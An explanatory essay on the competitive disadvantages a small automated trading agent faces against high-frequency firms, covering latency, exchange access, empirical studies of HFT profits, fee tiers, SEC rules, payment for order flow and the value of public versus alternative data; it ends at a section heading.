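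A direct feed can also show more of the order book. In the small book at the start, a feed that carried only the best prices would show the offer of 100 shares at $100.02, but not the 300 shares behind it at $100.03. NYSE does not carry the consolidated feeds on its network called the LCN, so customers who want them have to use another of its networks. The consolidated feed is still good enough for a position held for days.

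The speed of trades that link two cities depends on how signals travel between them. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, about 50% faster than light in ordinary glass fibre. Over 1,000 km, roughly the distance from London to northern Italy, a microwave signal takes about 3,300 microseconds and light in a perfectly straight fibre takes about 5,000. The difference of about 1,700 microseconds is very large by the standards of the London races. Hollow-core fibre, which carries light through a channel of air or gas, is nearly as fast as microwave and keeps working in heavy rain, which can interrupt a radio link.

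Risk.net's *Euronext microwave link aims to cut HFT advantage in Europe* cites three unnamed sources who say the exchange group Euronext plans to offer banks a microwave connection between London and its main data centre in Italy, because high-frequency firms that already use microwave have an advantage over them in European shares. If they are right, size alone does not make a firm fast, since some of the largest financial companies in the world need an exchange's help to get a link that their smaller rivals already have.

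### Permission to connect

An American stock exchange accepts orders only from its members, which are registered brokers. Other traders have to go through a member. The closest substitute for membership is sponsored access, where a client's orders go directly to the exchange under the member's name.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker to apply its own checks, including credit limits and tests for obvious mistakes, before a client's order reaches the exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let clients' orders through unchecked, which saved a little time. Now even a fast client's orders have to pass through its broker's controls, unless the client becomes a broker itself and takes on the cost of regulation.

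Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets (2014) observed in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that an individual can buy a server at the exchange and trade on the same terms as established competitors. The rules allow this, but a broker is responsible for its clients' errors, and the commissions from a $10,000 account would hardly be worth the trouble.

### Do faster firms earn more?

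The best evidence on whether speed pays comes from Sweden. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses records from Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, of every trade in 25 large Swedish shares from January 2010 to December 2014. The records cover all trading venues and identify the traders.

Twenty-five firms described themselves as high-frequency traders, either on their own websites or by belonging to the industry's European lobby group. The working paper's results cover the 16 that traded at least SEK 10 million a day on at least 50 days. Excluding the other nine loses little, because they accounted for only 0.13% of the group's trading volume.

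The records did not include the speed of each firm's machines, so Baron and colleagues inferred it from pairs of trades. In the first trade, someone traded against an order the firm had posted. In the second, within a second of the first, the firm traded against someone else's posted order in the same share on the same venue. The second trade was probably a reaction to the first, so they treated the time between the two as a reaction time. They set each firm's speed for the month at the 0.1th percentile of these times, meaning that only 0.1% of its reactions were faster.

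This measure has weaknesses. The second trade may have had another cause, the timestamps came from a data company's servers rather than the exchange, and a firm that never responded in this way would look slower than it was. But such errors would normally make the link between speed and profit look weaker than it is.

The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The median firm's reaction time averaged 22.5 milliseconds (22,500 microseconds) over the five years, and the slowest tenth of firms took half a second or more. A retail trader with a well-placed connection might react as fast as some of these self-described high-frequency firms.

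Revenue was just as uneven. The median firm made SEK 6,990 (about $900) a day in the 25 shares, while a firm at the 90th percentile made SEK 61,354 (about $7,900), at the exchange rate at the end of 2014. At least a quarter of the firms lost money even before fees and running costs. By contrast, Virtu, one of the firms in the sample, told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days across all its markets.

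What mattered was a firm's rank. Once Baron and colleagues took account of whether a firm was the fastest, or among the five fastest, its reaction time in microseconds had no clear effect on revenue. For firms that were otherwise typical, their estimates imply:

| Speed rank that month | Revenue per day |
|---|---|
| Fastest | SEK 50,984 |
| Second to fifth | SEK 26,345 |
| Sixth or lower | SEK 10,894 |

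The standard error of the gap between the top two rows is about half the gap itself, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. When the researchers ranked firms by average reaction time instead, the fastest firm's lead over the next four was no longer statistically significant. When they counted how often each firm was first to post an offer at a newly vacant price, its lead was about twice as large. Fast firms do better on all three measures, but the estimated value of being the fastest varies.

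The fastest firms traded more, as the race model predicts, but did not clearly earn more per krona traded. Slow firms were therefore not obviously worse at judging prices.

Nearly all firms earned tiny margins. The median firm made SEK 56.5 per SEK 1 million traded, a little under 0.6 bp, before exchange fees. At that margin, the newcomer agent would have to trade about $258,000 a day to earn its $14.60, turning over its account 26 times. To cover the cheapest NYSE rent as well, it would need to trade more than $1.5 million a day. High-frequency firms can trade such large volumes because they can reuse the same capital within seconds and pay very little per trade.

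### What happened when some firms got faster

The link between rank and revenue might have another explanation, such as good firms hiring better programmers and also buying better equipment. Two upgrades at the Stockholm exchange helped to test this. On 14 March 2011 and 17 September 2012, the exchange offered co-located customers a faster connection. Only some took it up, so a few firms changed rank.

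Baron and colleagues compared each firm's results in the month before an upgrade with those in the second month after it. The three firms that rose in rank increased their average revenue from SEK 9,537 to SEK 52,770 a day. The four that fell in rank averaged SEK 31,557 a day before the upgrade and SEK 32,811 after. The firms that rose gained about SEK 42,000 a day more than those that fell. Their trading volume also increased, while the other group's decreased.

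This is some evidence that speed raises revenue, but it rests on seven cases, and Baron and colleagues call it suggestive. It also falls short of a true experiment because the firms chose whether to upgrade. A firm about to expand in Sweden would have had good reason to buy the faster line and might have earned more even without it.

In the same results, the firms that had lost rank were still earning SEK 282 on each million traded after the upgrades, compared with SEK 88 for the firms that had overtaken them. The overtaken firms presumably had some other skill, and a newcomer without one could not expect to do as well just by buying the faster line.

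The peer-reviewed version, *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019), kept both main conclusions, that relative speed explains large differences in performance and that firms did better when an upgrade improved their rank.

### What speed costs a large firm

The Swedish data do not include costs, so the working paper uses the public accounts of five trading firms. In 2014 Virtu spent 10% of its trading revenue (about $69 million) on communications and data processing, and KCG, another large American firm, spent 11.8% (about $150 million). After trading costs of all kinds, Virtu kept 40% of its revenue as profit and KCG kept 47.6%.

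Baron and colleagues concluded that technology costs are small relative to revenue, so the firms with the highest revenue were probably the most profitable. This is convincing for large firms. But such cost and revenue figures exist mainly for firms that have already succeeded, so they cannot show how much of a burden the same costs are for an entrant with hardly any revenue.

The Swedish market alone would not have paid for such equipment. All the high-frequency firms together made about SEK 258,000 a day in the 25 shares, or around $8 million a year, which is a small fraction of what Virtu spent on communications and data. A global firm can spread the cost of much the same system across dozens of markets, while an entrant that starts in one market has to recover the whole cost there.

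### How entrants fared

Baron and colleagues also found that firms new to trading a particular share earned SEK 1,900 a day less per share in their first month than firms that had been there longer, and SEK 3,050 less in their second. Established firms averaged about SEK 1,430 per share, so entrants were losing money on average. By the third month the shortfall was SEK 780, too small to distinguish from chance.

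Entrants also reacted more slowly, by about 44 milliseconds in the first month, 135 in the second and 23 in the third. The gap did not shrink steadily, which suggests that a few very slow firms may be driving the averages. But an entrant behind by any of these amounts had no chance in a race.

Entrants were also more likely than established firms to stop trading a share, though the working paper is inconsistent about how much more likely. Its text gives the added risk in the first month as 1.4% a day, while the scale on its results table implies about 0.15%. The table is almost certainly right. If the rates were ten times higher, there would have been well over a thousand exits, but the researchers counted only a firm's final departure from each share, so 16 firms trading 25 shares could produce at most 400. At the lower rate, an entrant had about a 4% chance of leaving a share within its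 first month, compared with 1% for an established firm.

The study counted a firm as an "entrant" if it was new to a particular share, even if it already traded others. Some entrants were probably large international firms adding one more Swedish stock. If even they lost money for two months, a firm new to trading would presumably do worse, although the study did not measure that.

The established firms kept their position. A firm that did well in one month tended to do well in the next, and the industry's total revenue did not fall over the five years, even though new firms entered and reaction times shrank. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as if three firms had split it equally.

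### How established firms responded in Canada

The Bank of Canada paper gives a more hopeful picture of entry. Brogaard and colleagues used records up to September 2012 from Alpha, a Canadian trading venue that opened in November 2008. They identified 17 firms as high-frequency because these firms switched often between buying and selling and held little overnight. They examined 240 occasions when one of these firms started trading a share on Alpha. For each, they compared the ten trading days before and after with the same days in 30 similar shares that no high-frequency firm had just entered.

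The entrants averaged 15% of the share's daily volume on Alpha in their first ten days. High-frequency firms already trading the share lost 2.9 percentage points of the total volume on average. The first two firms to enter a share also increased the total that high-frequency firms traded, but later entrants mostly took volume from their rivals. High-frequency firms' combined trading levelled off at between 40% and 50% of total volume, which suggests that only part of the order flow was attractive to them.

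When the entrant was mainly a market maker, the incumbents responded by narrowing their best spread by about 0.8 bp, from an average of 4.5 bp. The entrants' own spreads averaged 5.6 bp, so they won business without generally offering the best price. When the entrant was mainly a taker, the incumbents became less successful at trading just before the price moved in their favour. In both cases the entrant reduced the profit opportunity that had presumably attracted it.

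The effect on revenue is much less certain. Incumbents' revenue fell by an estimated $27 per $10,000 traded, but the fall was not statistically significant. Revenue for all high-frequency firms together fell by $36 per $10,000, which was significant. Brogaard and colleagues inferred from the larger fall that entrants earned less than incumbents, perhaps because the entrants were still learning or were accepting losses to drive rivals out.

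These amounts look far too high to be ordinary trading margins. Before the entry, the incumbents supposedly made $34 per $10,000, or 34 bp, although their best spread was 4.5 bp. The median Swedish firm made less than 0.6 bp. The researchers had data only from Alpha, so if a firm bought shares there and sold them in Toronto, their method would have treated the purchase as an open position and valued it at the day's average price. This could produce large gains and losses that never happened. The results on volume and spreads do not have this problem.

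The sample also favours successful entrants. Brogaard and colleagues left out 43 occasions when the entrant traded less than 2% of a share's daily volume, and those cases are the most like a small newcomer's. Alpha was also new, which gave the first arrivals an opening they would not have had on an established exchange. The study shows that a capable firm could take business from other fast firms, but not that a beginner could.

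### Firms that broke through

XTX Markets, which Alex Gerko founded in London in 2015, became one of the largest traders of currencies and European shares by relying more on statistical forecasts than on speed. That is encouraging for anyone who cannot afford the fastest connection. But XTX came out of GSA Capital, an established hedge fund, so unlike an agent that starts with a server and no money, it began with experienced people and a working trading business.

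Flow Traders, a Dutch firm that specialises in exchange-traded funds, also grew quickly. Its trading revenue rose from €125.1 million in 2012 to €400.1 million in 2015, according to the accounts that Baron and colleagues collected. It was already a substantial business in 2012, so it is a better example of growth than of new entry.

Established firms can also fall behind. GETCO, one of the leading American high-frequency firms of the 2000s, saw its trading revenue fall from $955 million in 2009 to $527 million in 2012. Over the same period, its spending on communications and data processing rose from about $43 million to about $91 million, or from 4.5% of revenue to 17.2%. Baron and colleagues saw no clear time trend in firms' fixed costs, but GETCO's spending looks very much like an upward trend.

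GETCO merged in 2013 with Knight Capital, which had lost more than $400 million in less than an hour in August 2012 because of faulty trading software. Virtu bought the combined firm, KCG, in 2017. GETCO's decline left more room for other firms, but the surviving customers and technology went to Virtu, which was already a large competitor.

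## What does a trade cost a small customer compared with a large firm?

A trader that doesn't compete on speed still pays for every trade, and exchanges generally charge their largest customers the least. On a crypto exchange, a newcomer agent's higher fees can wipe out the profit a large firm would make from the same correct forecast. Fees matter much less in American shares, because most retail brokers charge no commission and often get their customers a slightly better price than the exchange displays.

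### Fees, rebates and tiers

Most American share exchanges use maker-taker pricing. The taker pays the exchange a fee, and the exchange passes much of it to the market maker as a rebate, to attract good quotes. The SEC's *Volume-Based Exchange Transaction Pricing for NMS Stocks* (2023) lists nine exchanges that priced this way in March 2023, which together handled almost 90% of exchange trading. Four others charged the market maker and paid the taker.

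The rates usually depend on volume. An exchange publishes fee tiers, and a member reaches a better tier by accounting for a larger percentage of all US stock trading that month. A tier might require 0.10% of the market's volume, which is 10 million shares a day if 10 billion change hands daily. The newcomer agent's $10,000 buys 100 shares at $100 each, so even if the agent could join the exchange, it would have to trade its whole account 100,000 times a day to qualify.

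Crypto exchanges have tiers too, usually with much higher fees at the bottom. The table compares Nasdaq's standard rates for ordinary displayed orders with the 2025 fee schedule of Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures. These contracts follow the price of a coin and never expire. All figures are in bp of the amount traded. Nasdaq charges by the share, so its figures are for a $100 share, on which 1 cent is 1 bp.

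| Exchange and type of order | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq (March 2023), taking | pays 0.30 | pays 0.30 |
| Nasdaq (March 2023), posting | earns 0.13 | earns 0.305 |
| Hyperliquid (2025), taking | pays 4.5 | pays 2.4 |
| Hyperliquid (2025), posting | pays 1.5 | pays nothing |

The gap between Nasdaq's rebates is less than a fifth of a cent per share, but for a firm that posts 100 million shares a day it comes to $175,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. The gap is also large relative to trading margins. The median high-frequency firm in Sweden made a little under 0.6 bp on what it traded, so a rebate of 0.3 bp would equal about half of that.

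Nasdaq has changed individual rates since 2023 but kept the tiers. In July 2025 it added a rebate of 0.29 cents a share for members whose posted orders supply more than 0.50% of the market's volume and who meet other conditions, according to PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Dangles Tiny Credits to Lure More Market Liquidity* (2025), an automated summary of the official notice. In its filing, Nasdaq (2026) still measures tiers against total market volume.

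Exchanges used to apply the best tier a member reached in a month to all its trades that month. Since February 2026 Nasdaq has used the previous month's volume instead, because members must now be able to work out their fees when they trade, according to PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Tweaks Fees to Play Nice with SEC's New Rules*. This probably hurts entrants, since a new member would presumably trade at the basic rates for its first month, however much it traded.

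### One forecast, three results

Suppose a trader correctly predicts that a coin's price will rise by 6 bp on average, and the spread is 1 bp. The newcomer agent buys and later sells as a taker, so it pays the spread once and Hyperliquid's 4.5 bp fee twice. A large firm could make the same trades at the top-tier fee, or post both orders and earn the spread.

| Trader | Price move | Spread | Fees | Result |
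|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer agent, taking twice | +6 | −1 | −9 | −4 bp |
| Large firm, taking twice | +6 | −1 | −4.8 | +0.2 bp |
| Large firm, posting twice | +6 | +1 | 0 | +7 bp |

On a $10,000 trade, the agent loses $4 and the firm that posts makes $7. The agent needs a predicted move of more than 10 bp to break even. Even with a forecast of 9 bp, it would lose money on a trade that would earn the firm 7 bp with a weaker forecast.

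The 7 bp is the most the firm can expect, because it leaves out adverse selection.

### Why posting does not rescue a slow trader

The agent could also post its orders and pay 1.5 bp a side instead of 4.5. If both orders always filled, it would make 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 bp instead of losing 4. But a posted order fills only when someone wants to trade against it, and for a slow trader that tends to happen when the price is moving against it.

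Exchanges normally fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. Suppose orders for 5,000 shares are already waiting at the bid when the agent adds its order for 100. If the price is about to rise, few people want to sell. Perhaps 2,000 shares trade, all with buyers at the front of the queue, and the price rises before the agent's order is filled. If bad news arrives instead, the faster buyers cancel, sellers trade with everyone who is left, and the agent gets its 100 shares just before they lose value.

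This can ruin a good forecast. Let the price rise by 12 bp in 75 cases out of 100 and fall by 12 bp in the other 25, so that the average move is the same 6 bp as before. Suppose the agent's order fills in only 15 of the 75 rises, but in all 25 falls. Its average result on the trades it actually makes is

(15 × 12 − 25 × 12) ÷ 40 = −3 bp.

Earning the spread raises this to −2 bp, but two posting fees lower it to −5 bp, which is worse than the result from taking. The fill rates are invented, but the slower market makers in the London races did lose money this way.

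The agent can reduce the damage by posting only in quiet periods or cancelling its orders before scheduled announcements. It can also give up waiting and take liquidity, but by then the price has often moved, and it also pays the full taker fee. A slow trader is safer assuming taker costs when testing a strategy, because a simulation that fills every posted order whenever the price touches it will usually make the strategy look far too profitable.

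### The proposal to ban volume tiers

In October 2023 the SEC proposed to ban volume-based pricing for customers' orders in American shares, to help small brokers compete with large ones for customers. The vote was 3–2 along party lines, according to the law firm Sidley (2023). Exchanges could still have offered volume tiers to members trading with their own money, provided they disclosed each month how many members qualified for each tier. Jane Street or Citadel Securities would therefore have kept their discounts when trading for themselves.

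The SEC argued that volume-based pricing tiers reinforce the advantage of large brokers. A small broker on a poor tier can get a better price by sending its orders through a large rival. Those orders then count towards the rival's volume and help it reach a still better tier.

Some of the SEC's evidence for favouritism came from Chris Concannon, a Cboe executive, who told an SEC meeting in 2018 that five of Cboe's ten largest members received a cheque each month, even after paying for their data and connections. At Nasdaq's published rates, a taker can pay 0.30 cents a share while a market maker on the best rebate receives 0.305 cents. The exchange loses money on such a trade and has to recover the loss from smaller members or from what it charges for data and connections.

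The schedules are also complicated. In March 2023 NYSE had 93 volume-based price levels, Nasdaq had 74, and some exchanges had none. Exchanges with more tiers also had larger market shares, with a correlation of 0.87, while the basic rebate had little connection with market share. But this comparison covers only 16 exchanges, and the causation could run the other way, since a large exchange can more easily sustain a complicated schedule. The SEC acknowledged both problems.

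An older experiment, in which Nasdaq cut both its fees and its rebates on 14 stocks, is better evidence that rebates attract market makers. The number of shares Nasdaq displayed at the market's best price fell by 45% on average, and the five firms that had supplied the most quotes went from 44.5% of the total to 28.7%. Nasdaq also lost trading volume to rivals, even though it had become cheaper for takers. Large market makers evidently care about rebates, though the experiment did not test tiers separately.

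One of the SEC's own results weakens the case for the rule it proposed. The agency measured how heavily members concentrated their orders on a few exchanges, relative to a benchmark in which orders were spread in proportion to the exchanges' sizes. Customers' orders were 11% more concentrated than the benchmark, while members' own trades were 31% more concentrated. If tiers distorted where orders went, the effect seems to have been larger for members' own trades, which the ban would not have covered.

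The large exchanges opposed the ban, while smaller exchanges and consumer advocates supported it, according to the magazine Chief Investment Officer. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, called the proposal "a mistake" that would put retail traders at a disadvantage and raise trading costs. The large exchanges had an interest in keeping their tiers, but the Nasdaq experiment gives their argument some support, because displayed quotes got smaller when rebates fell. Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, wrote in *Fears for Tiers* (2023) that it seemed to come from fear "not rooted in reality".

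The SEC dropped the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) gives no reason except that the agency no longer intends to issue final rules. If the SEC changed its mind, it would have to issue a new proposal.

### The cap on access fees

A separate rule caps what an exchange can charge takers. The cap for most shares is 0.3 cents a share, which is why so many exchanges charge exactly that. Under Rule 611, a broker generally cannot trade at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. The law firm Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized* explains that without a cap, an exchange could display the best price and then charge so much for access that the price was no longer the best.

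In September 2024 the SEC voted to lower the cap to 0.1 cents and to cut the tick from one cent to half a cent for shares whose average spread is 1.5 cents or less. Cboe and others challenged the changes in court, and the SEC suspended them while the case was pending. The court rejected the challenge in October 2025, but the SEC then gave the industry until November 2026 to comply.

The lower cap is still not in force in December 2026. In June, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed it again, to the first business day of November 2027. Brokers and exchanges had complained that they already had too many other changes to make in 2026, including the introduction of 23-hour trading.

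It may never take effect in its present form. The SEC has also proposed to abolish Rule 611, and SIFMA's *Supplemental Request for Immediate Extension* points out that the agency might then decide a cap on access fees is unnecessary. According to the investor newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), a senior SEC official said in October that Rule 611 would likely end in the first quarter of 2027, with new decisions on access fees at the same time.

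The lower cap would matter a great deal to a large market maker, because an exchange that collects 0.1 cents a share from takers cannot easily pay rebates of 0.3 cents. The newcomer agent would save at most 20 cents each time it bought 100 shares, and only if its broker passed on the exchange's fee. The smaller tick could help the agent more. If the spread on a $100 share fell from 1 cent to half a cent, the agent would save 50 cents on each round trip of 100 shares.

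### When the retail customer pays less

Most American retail brokers charge no commission on share trades and usually do not pass on exchange fees. Small regulatory charges remain, but Gayed (2026), in *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*, reports that FINRA, the industry's regulator, set its own fee on trades to zero for the last three months of 2026.

If the agent uses its 6 bp forecast to trade a $100 share with a 1-cent spread, it pays 1 bp for the spread and almost nothing else. It earns 5 bp, compared with a loss of 4 bp on Hyperliquid. Three such trades a day with the whole account would bring in $15, just enough to cover the $14.60 a day it needs. But 5 bp on a round trip is 2.5 bp per dollar traded, more than four times what the median Swedish high-frequency firm earned. Trading costs would not stop the agent, but the agent would have to find an unusually good forecast three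 times a day.

Brokers can offer free trades partly because wholesalers pay them for their customers' orders, a practice called payment for order flow. Suppose the bid is $100.00, the ask is $100.02 and a retail customer wants to buy 100 shares. The broker sends the order to a wholesaler, which sells the shares from its own account at $100.017. The customer pays 30 cents less than at the ask. If each share is worth $100.01, the midpoint, the wholesaler makes 70 cents on the trade. It might pay the broker 20 cents of that and keep the other 50.

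The wholesaler can offer retail customers a better price than a market maker on an exchange can because it faces less adverse selection. Its customers are mostly individuals, and their orders, on average, predict little about how prices will move in the next few minutes.

How much a small customer pays to trade depends on the broker. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Christopher Schwarz, Brad Barber and colleagues sent about 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers. Before any commission, the average cost of a round trip ranged from 0.07% of its value in the cheapest account to 0.46% in the most expensive, or from $7 to $46 on $10,000. Wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade, and differences in payment for order flow did not explain the gap.

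These averages must include many shares with wide spreads, because an order filled at the displayed price or better in a share with a 1 bp spread cannot cost 46 bp. An agent that trades only shares of the largest companies would pay much less. Still, choosing the right broker could easily save it more than anything the SEC has done about fees. It could run the same experiment itself with very small orders.

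Critics of payment for order flow accept that retail customers often get a better price than the one displayed, but argue that they would do better still if wholesalers had to compete for each order. The SEC's proposed Order Competition Rule would have required wholesalers to put many retail orders through an auction before filling them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, in the same notice as its proposed ban on tiers.

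### What if the customer's orders are informed?

A retail agent with a good forecast gets a price meant for people who have none. In the wholesaler example, suppose the share's value rises by 6 cents, on average, after the agent buys. The wholesaler sold at 0.7 cents above the midpoint and paid the broker 0.2 cents, so it loses 5.5 cents a share, or $5.50 on the order. That loss cancels its profit on 11 ordinary orders of the same size, so it has a strong incentive to notice such an agent.

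It can respond by giving the broker's customers less improvement on the displayed price, or by passing orders to an exchange instead of filling them. As long as Rule 611 applies, it generally cannot fill a small order at a price worse than the best one displayed. Brokers have a separate duty to seek good execution for their customers. At worst, the agent would probably pay the full spread, plus perhaps an exchange fee of 0.3 bp a side if the broker passes it on. Its profit would then fall from 5 bp to 4.4 bp, which would still be acceptable.

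A single account with $10,000 might also go unnoticed for a long time, because wholesalers often judge orders by the broker that sends them rather than by the individual customer. Wholesalers do not publish their pricing methods, so it is hard to know how quickly they would react. Many copies of the same agent trading the same way through one broker would be much easier to spot.

The agent could lose some retail privileges even if it never made a profit. NYSE's programme for giving retail orders better prices accepts only orders that come from a natural person and excludes those generated by a trading algorithm. American options exchanges reclassify a customer as a professional if it places more than 390 orders a day on average over a month, which usually means higher fees and a worse place in the queue. A program can easily reach that number, so an agent that trades options has to keep track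 of how many orders it places.

### Borrowing and selling short

A trade held overnight can also incur interest. If the agent borrows $10,000 from its broker at 8% a year to double its position, it pays $800 a year in interest and has to earn $4,450 instead of $3,650. A large firm that borrowed at 5% would pay $500 for the same loan. The difference is less than 1 bp a night, so it matters mainly for positions held for weeks.

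To profit from a fall in price, the agent has to sell short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Shares in large companies are usually easy to borrow, for a fee well under 1% a year. When many traders want to bet against a small company, the fee can exceed 50% a year, or about 14 bp a day, and the lender can demand the shares back at any time. Large firms can compare many lenders, while a retail customer has to accept whatever its broker can find. A strategy that appears to profit from shorting hard-to-borrow shares may therefore earn nothing after borrowing fees.

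## What data do established firms have that a newcomer cannot buy?

Established firms have records of their own trading, which no vendor sells. Such differences in data can lead two traders to different forecasts even when they have the same speed and fees. Other data is available to newcomers. Company filings, news and daily prices cost little or nothing, while card-spending records and satellite images are for sale at prices that make sense only for a large account.

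| Data | Examples | What it helps to forecast | Cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Filings, earnings calls, headlines, daily prices | How far a price still has to move after news | Free or cheap |
| Licensed | Card spending, satellite images, cleaned histories of the full order book | A company's sales before it reports them, or the next small price move | Often tens of thousands of dollars a year |
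| Trading records | Customers' orders, one's own fills and missed fills, one's own effect on prices | What a trade will really cost | Long experience of trading in volume |

### Public data and language models

A newcomer agent can download American companies' SEC filings and have its model read them. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes in the wording of filings predicted returns. Trading on news is even simpler. The agent uses its model to classify each headline as good or bad for the company, buys shares in companies with good news, shorts those with bad news, and holds for a day or two. This makes money if other traders are slow to understand the news.

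In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used GPT-4 to score headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the model's training data ended. On about 90% of days, the scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, because the price had already moved. But prices then drifted the same way for another day or two, especially after bad news and in small companies. A strategy that traded on the drift after overnight news earned 34 basis points a day before costs.

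If this strategy replaces all its positions every day, it makes two round trips to earn its 34 bp, one in the shares it buys and one in those it shorts, so it breaks even when a round trip costs 17 bp. In the experiment by Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, the average round trip cost 7 bp in the cheapest retail account and 46 bp in the most expensive. A trader using the cheapest account would have kept 20 bp a day if the strategy's shares cost no more to trade than those in the experiment, but shares in small companies usually cost more.

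The drift also shrank. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above cash divided by the volatility of its returns) was 2.97 over the whole period, but it fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. If volatility stayed the same, the return in 2024 was about 34 × 1.22 ÷ 2.97 = 14 bp a day, which two round trips at 7 bp each would have used up. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift. They suggest that wider use of language models caused the decline, which is plausible, though a Sharpe ratio measured over five months is very noisy.

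A strategy that trades less often loses less of its predicted return to trading costs. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025), the returns of a simple news-based rule fell significantly after costs, while a version that learned by trial and error kept a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 at a cost of 10 bp per trade. However, its reported turnover was 52% a year, so trading costs would take only about 5 bp from the annual return, which makes the result a weak test of whether the strategy can withstand them.

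Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, ran a harder test, mostly with cheap models of the kind a newcomer agent would use. The test covered 598 earnings announcements by 56 large American companies. Before each one, Wang gave the models recent headlines and prices, the results of similar companies and short-selling volumes. One model also received data on company insiders' share dealings. All of this information was free, and it was public before the model had to decide.

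Buying before every announcement earned an average of 18.1 bp per announcement after costs. Almost all of that gain came in 2020, and it was too small to distinguish from luck. No model did significantly better. Adding the short-selling data changed the result by about 4 bp at most in either direction, and adding the data on insiders' trades changed it by less than 2 bp. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method that used the same numbers but not the text, did at least as well as every model.

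Some models seemed to do better on older events. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker and the dates, it correctly guessed the direction for 59.2% of announcements from before its training cutoff, but only 53.3% of later ones. If an agent tests a strategy on old news, the results may therefore reflect its memory of what happened. Wang ran each model only once. The study also covers only large, closely watched companies, so it does not rule out a drift in smaller companies' shares.

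Public data looks much more valuable in a study that used no language model. Ed deHaan and colleagues built an "AI analyst" that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios every quarter using only public information. The results were so good that they spent a year looking for a mistake (Walsh, 2025). The average gain was $17.1 million a quarter. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), the program was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The simulation starts in 1990, about a decade before that method became standard, so fund managers could not have used it in the early years. The result is still the best reason to think that public data contains more than professionals extract from it.

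### Data at institutional prices

Alternative data is information about companies that comes from neither their financial accounts nor market prices. A firm that buys anonymised card records can add up spending at a restaurant chain, compare it with the same weeks a year earlier, and estimate sales before the chain reports them. Exchanges and data companies also sell full histories of the order book, which help with forecasts over much shorter periods. A researcher can find every moment when far more shares were waiting at the bid than at the ask, and measure how often the price then rose.

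Investment managers spent about $2.8 billion on alternative data in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to Neudata (2026), a consultancy that follows 2,805 datasets. It estimates that a typical dataset has around 20 clients. If those datasets account for all the spending, the average client pays about

$2.8 billion ÷ 2,805 ÷ 20 = $50,000 a year

for each one. This fits an older Neudata estimate, quoted by The Wealth Advisor, that most datasets cost between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, with some cheaper or free. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund alt data spending set to surge says new research* (2026) reports a survey in which 84% of investment firms spent between $500,000 and $2.5 million a year, including staff. Exabel, which ran the survey, sells alternative data analysis, and Neudata sells services to the same market, so both gain from the impression that everyone is buying. But even if the true figures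 were half as large, one average dataset would cost more than twice the newcomer agent's $10,000.

The agent could collect some of this data itself. Web-scraped data, such as prices and job advertisements copied from companies' websites, is one of the two largest categories of spending, according to Neudata's *Alternative data market trends in 2026* (2026). The agent can start copying prices today but cannot copy last year's, and it needs several years of prices to test a forecast of quarterly sales.

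### Who gained from counting cars

*On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images of car parks at 67,078 stores belonging to 44 large American retailers between 2011 and 2017. It compares the share of each retailer's parking spaces that were full with the share in the same quarter a year earlier. At 1,210 Target stores, for example, the share fell from 26.94% in the third quarter of 2015 to 26.37% in the third quarter of 2016.

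Katona and colleagues then simulated buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had filled up most and shorting the 25% whose car parks had emptied most, for the three days around each earnings announcement. The shares bought beat comparable shares by 1.66% and the shares shorted fell short by 3.10%, a difference of 4.76%. Fees for borrowing the shorted shares reduced this to 4.73%. The simulation left out other trading costs, but two round trips in the most expensive retail account would have cost only 0.92%.

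A retail trader could therefore have made money from the images but could not have afforded them. With $5,000 on each side, the newcomer agent would make about $237 a quarter, or $946 a year, before trading costs. The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If they cost $200,000, a trader would need about $1.06 million on each side to break even. Farboodi, Singal and colleagues find more generally in *Valuing Financial Data* that the same data is worth very different amounts to different investors.

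To see who gained, Katona and colleagues compared these retailers with similar ones that had no satellite coverage, before and after the images went on sale. Short sellers became better at anticipating bad results at the covered retailers. Individual investors' purchases became worse predictors of good results, and individuals bought more than they sold in the days before bad news. Spreads on the covered retailers' stocks widened by 19% as market makers protected themselves against better-informed traders.

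Small investors couldn't copy the short sellers either, because the public sees short positions only twice a month, after a delay. The images had been on sale for about three years before prices began to reflect the information ahead of announcements, so early buyers had a long time to profit. The data companies chose which retailers to cover, so the comparison is not a true experiment. The profits have probably shrunk since 2017 as more funds bought the images.

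Both this study and Wang's tried to forecast how shares would react to earnings. One used data that cost more than most people earn in a year and found a gap of nearly 5%, while the other used free data and found almost nothing. The comparison is loose because the companies and years differ, but the results are what one would expect if traders have already traded on the cheap information.

### What a wholesaler learns from its customers

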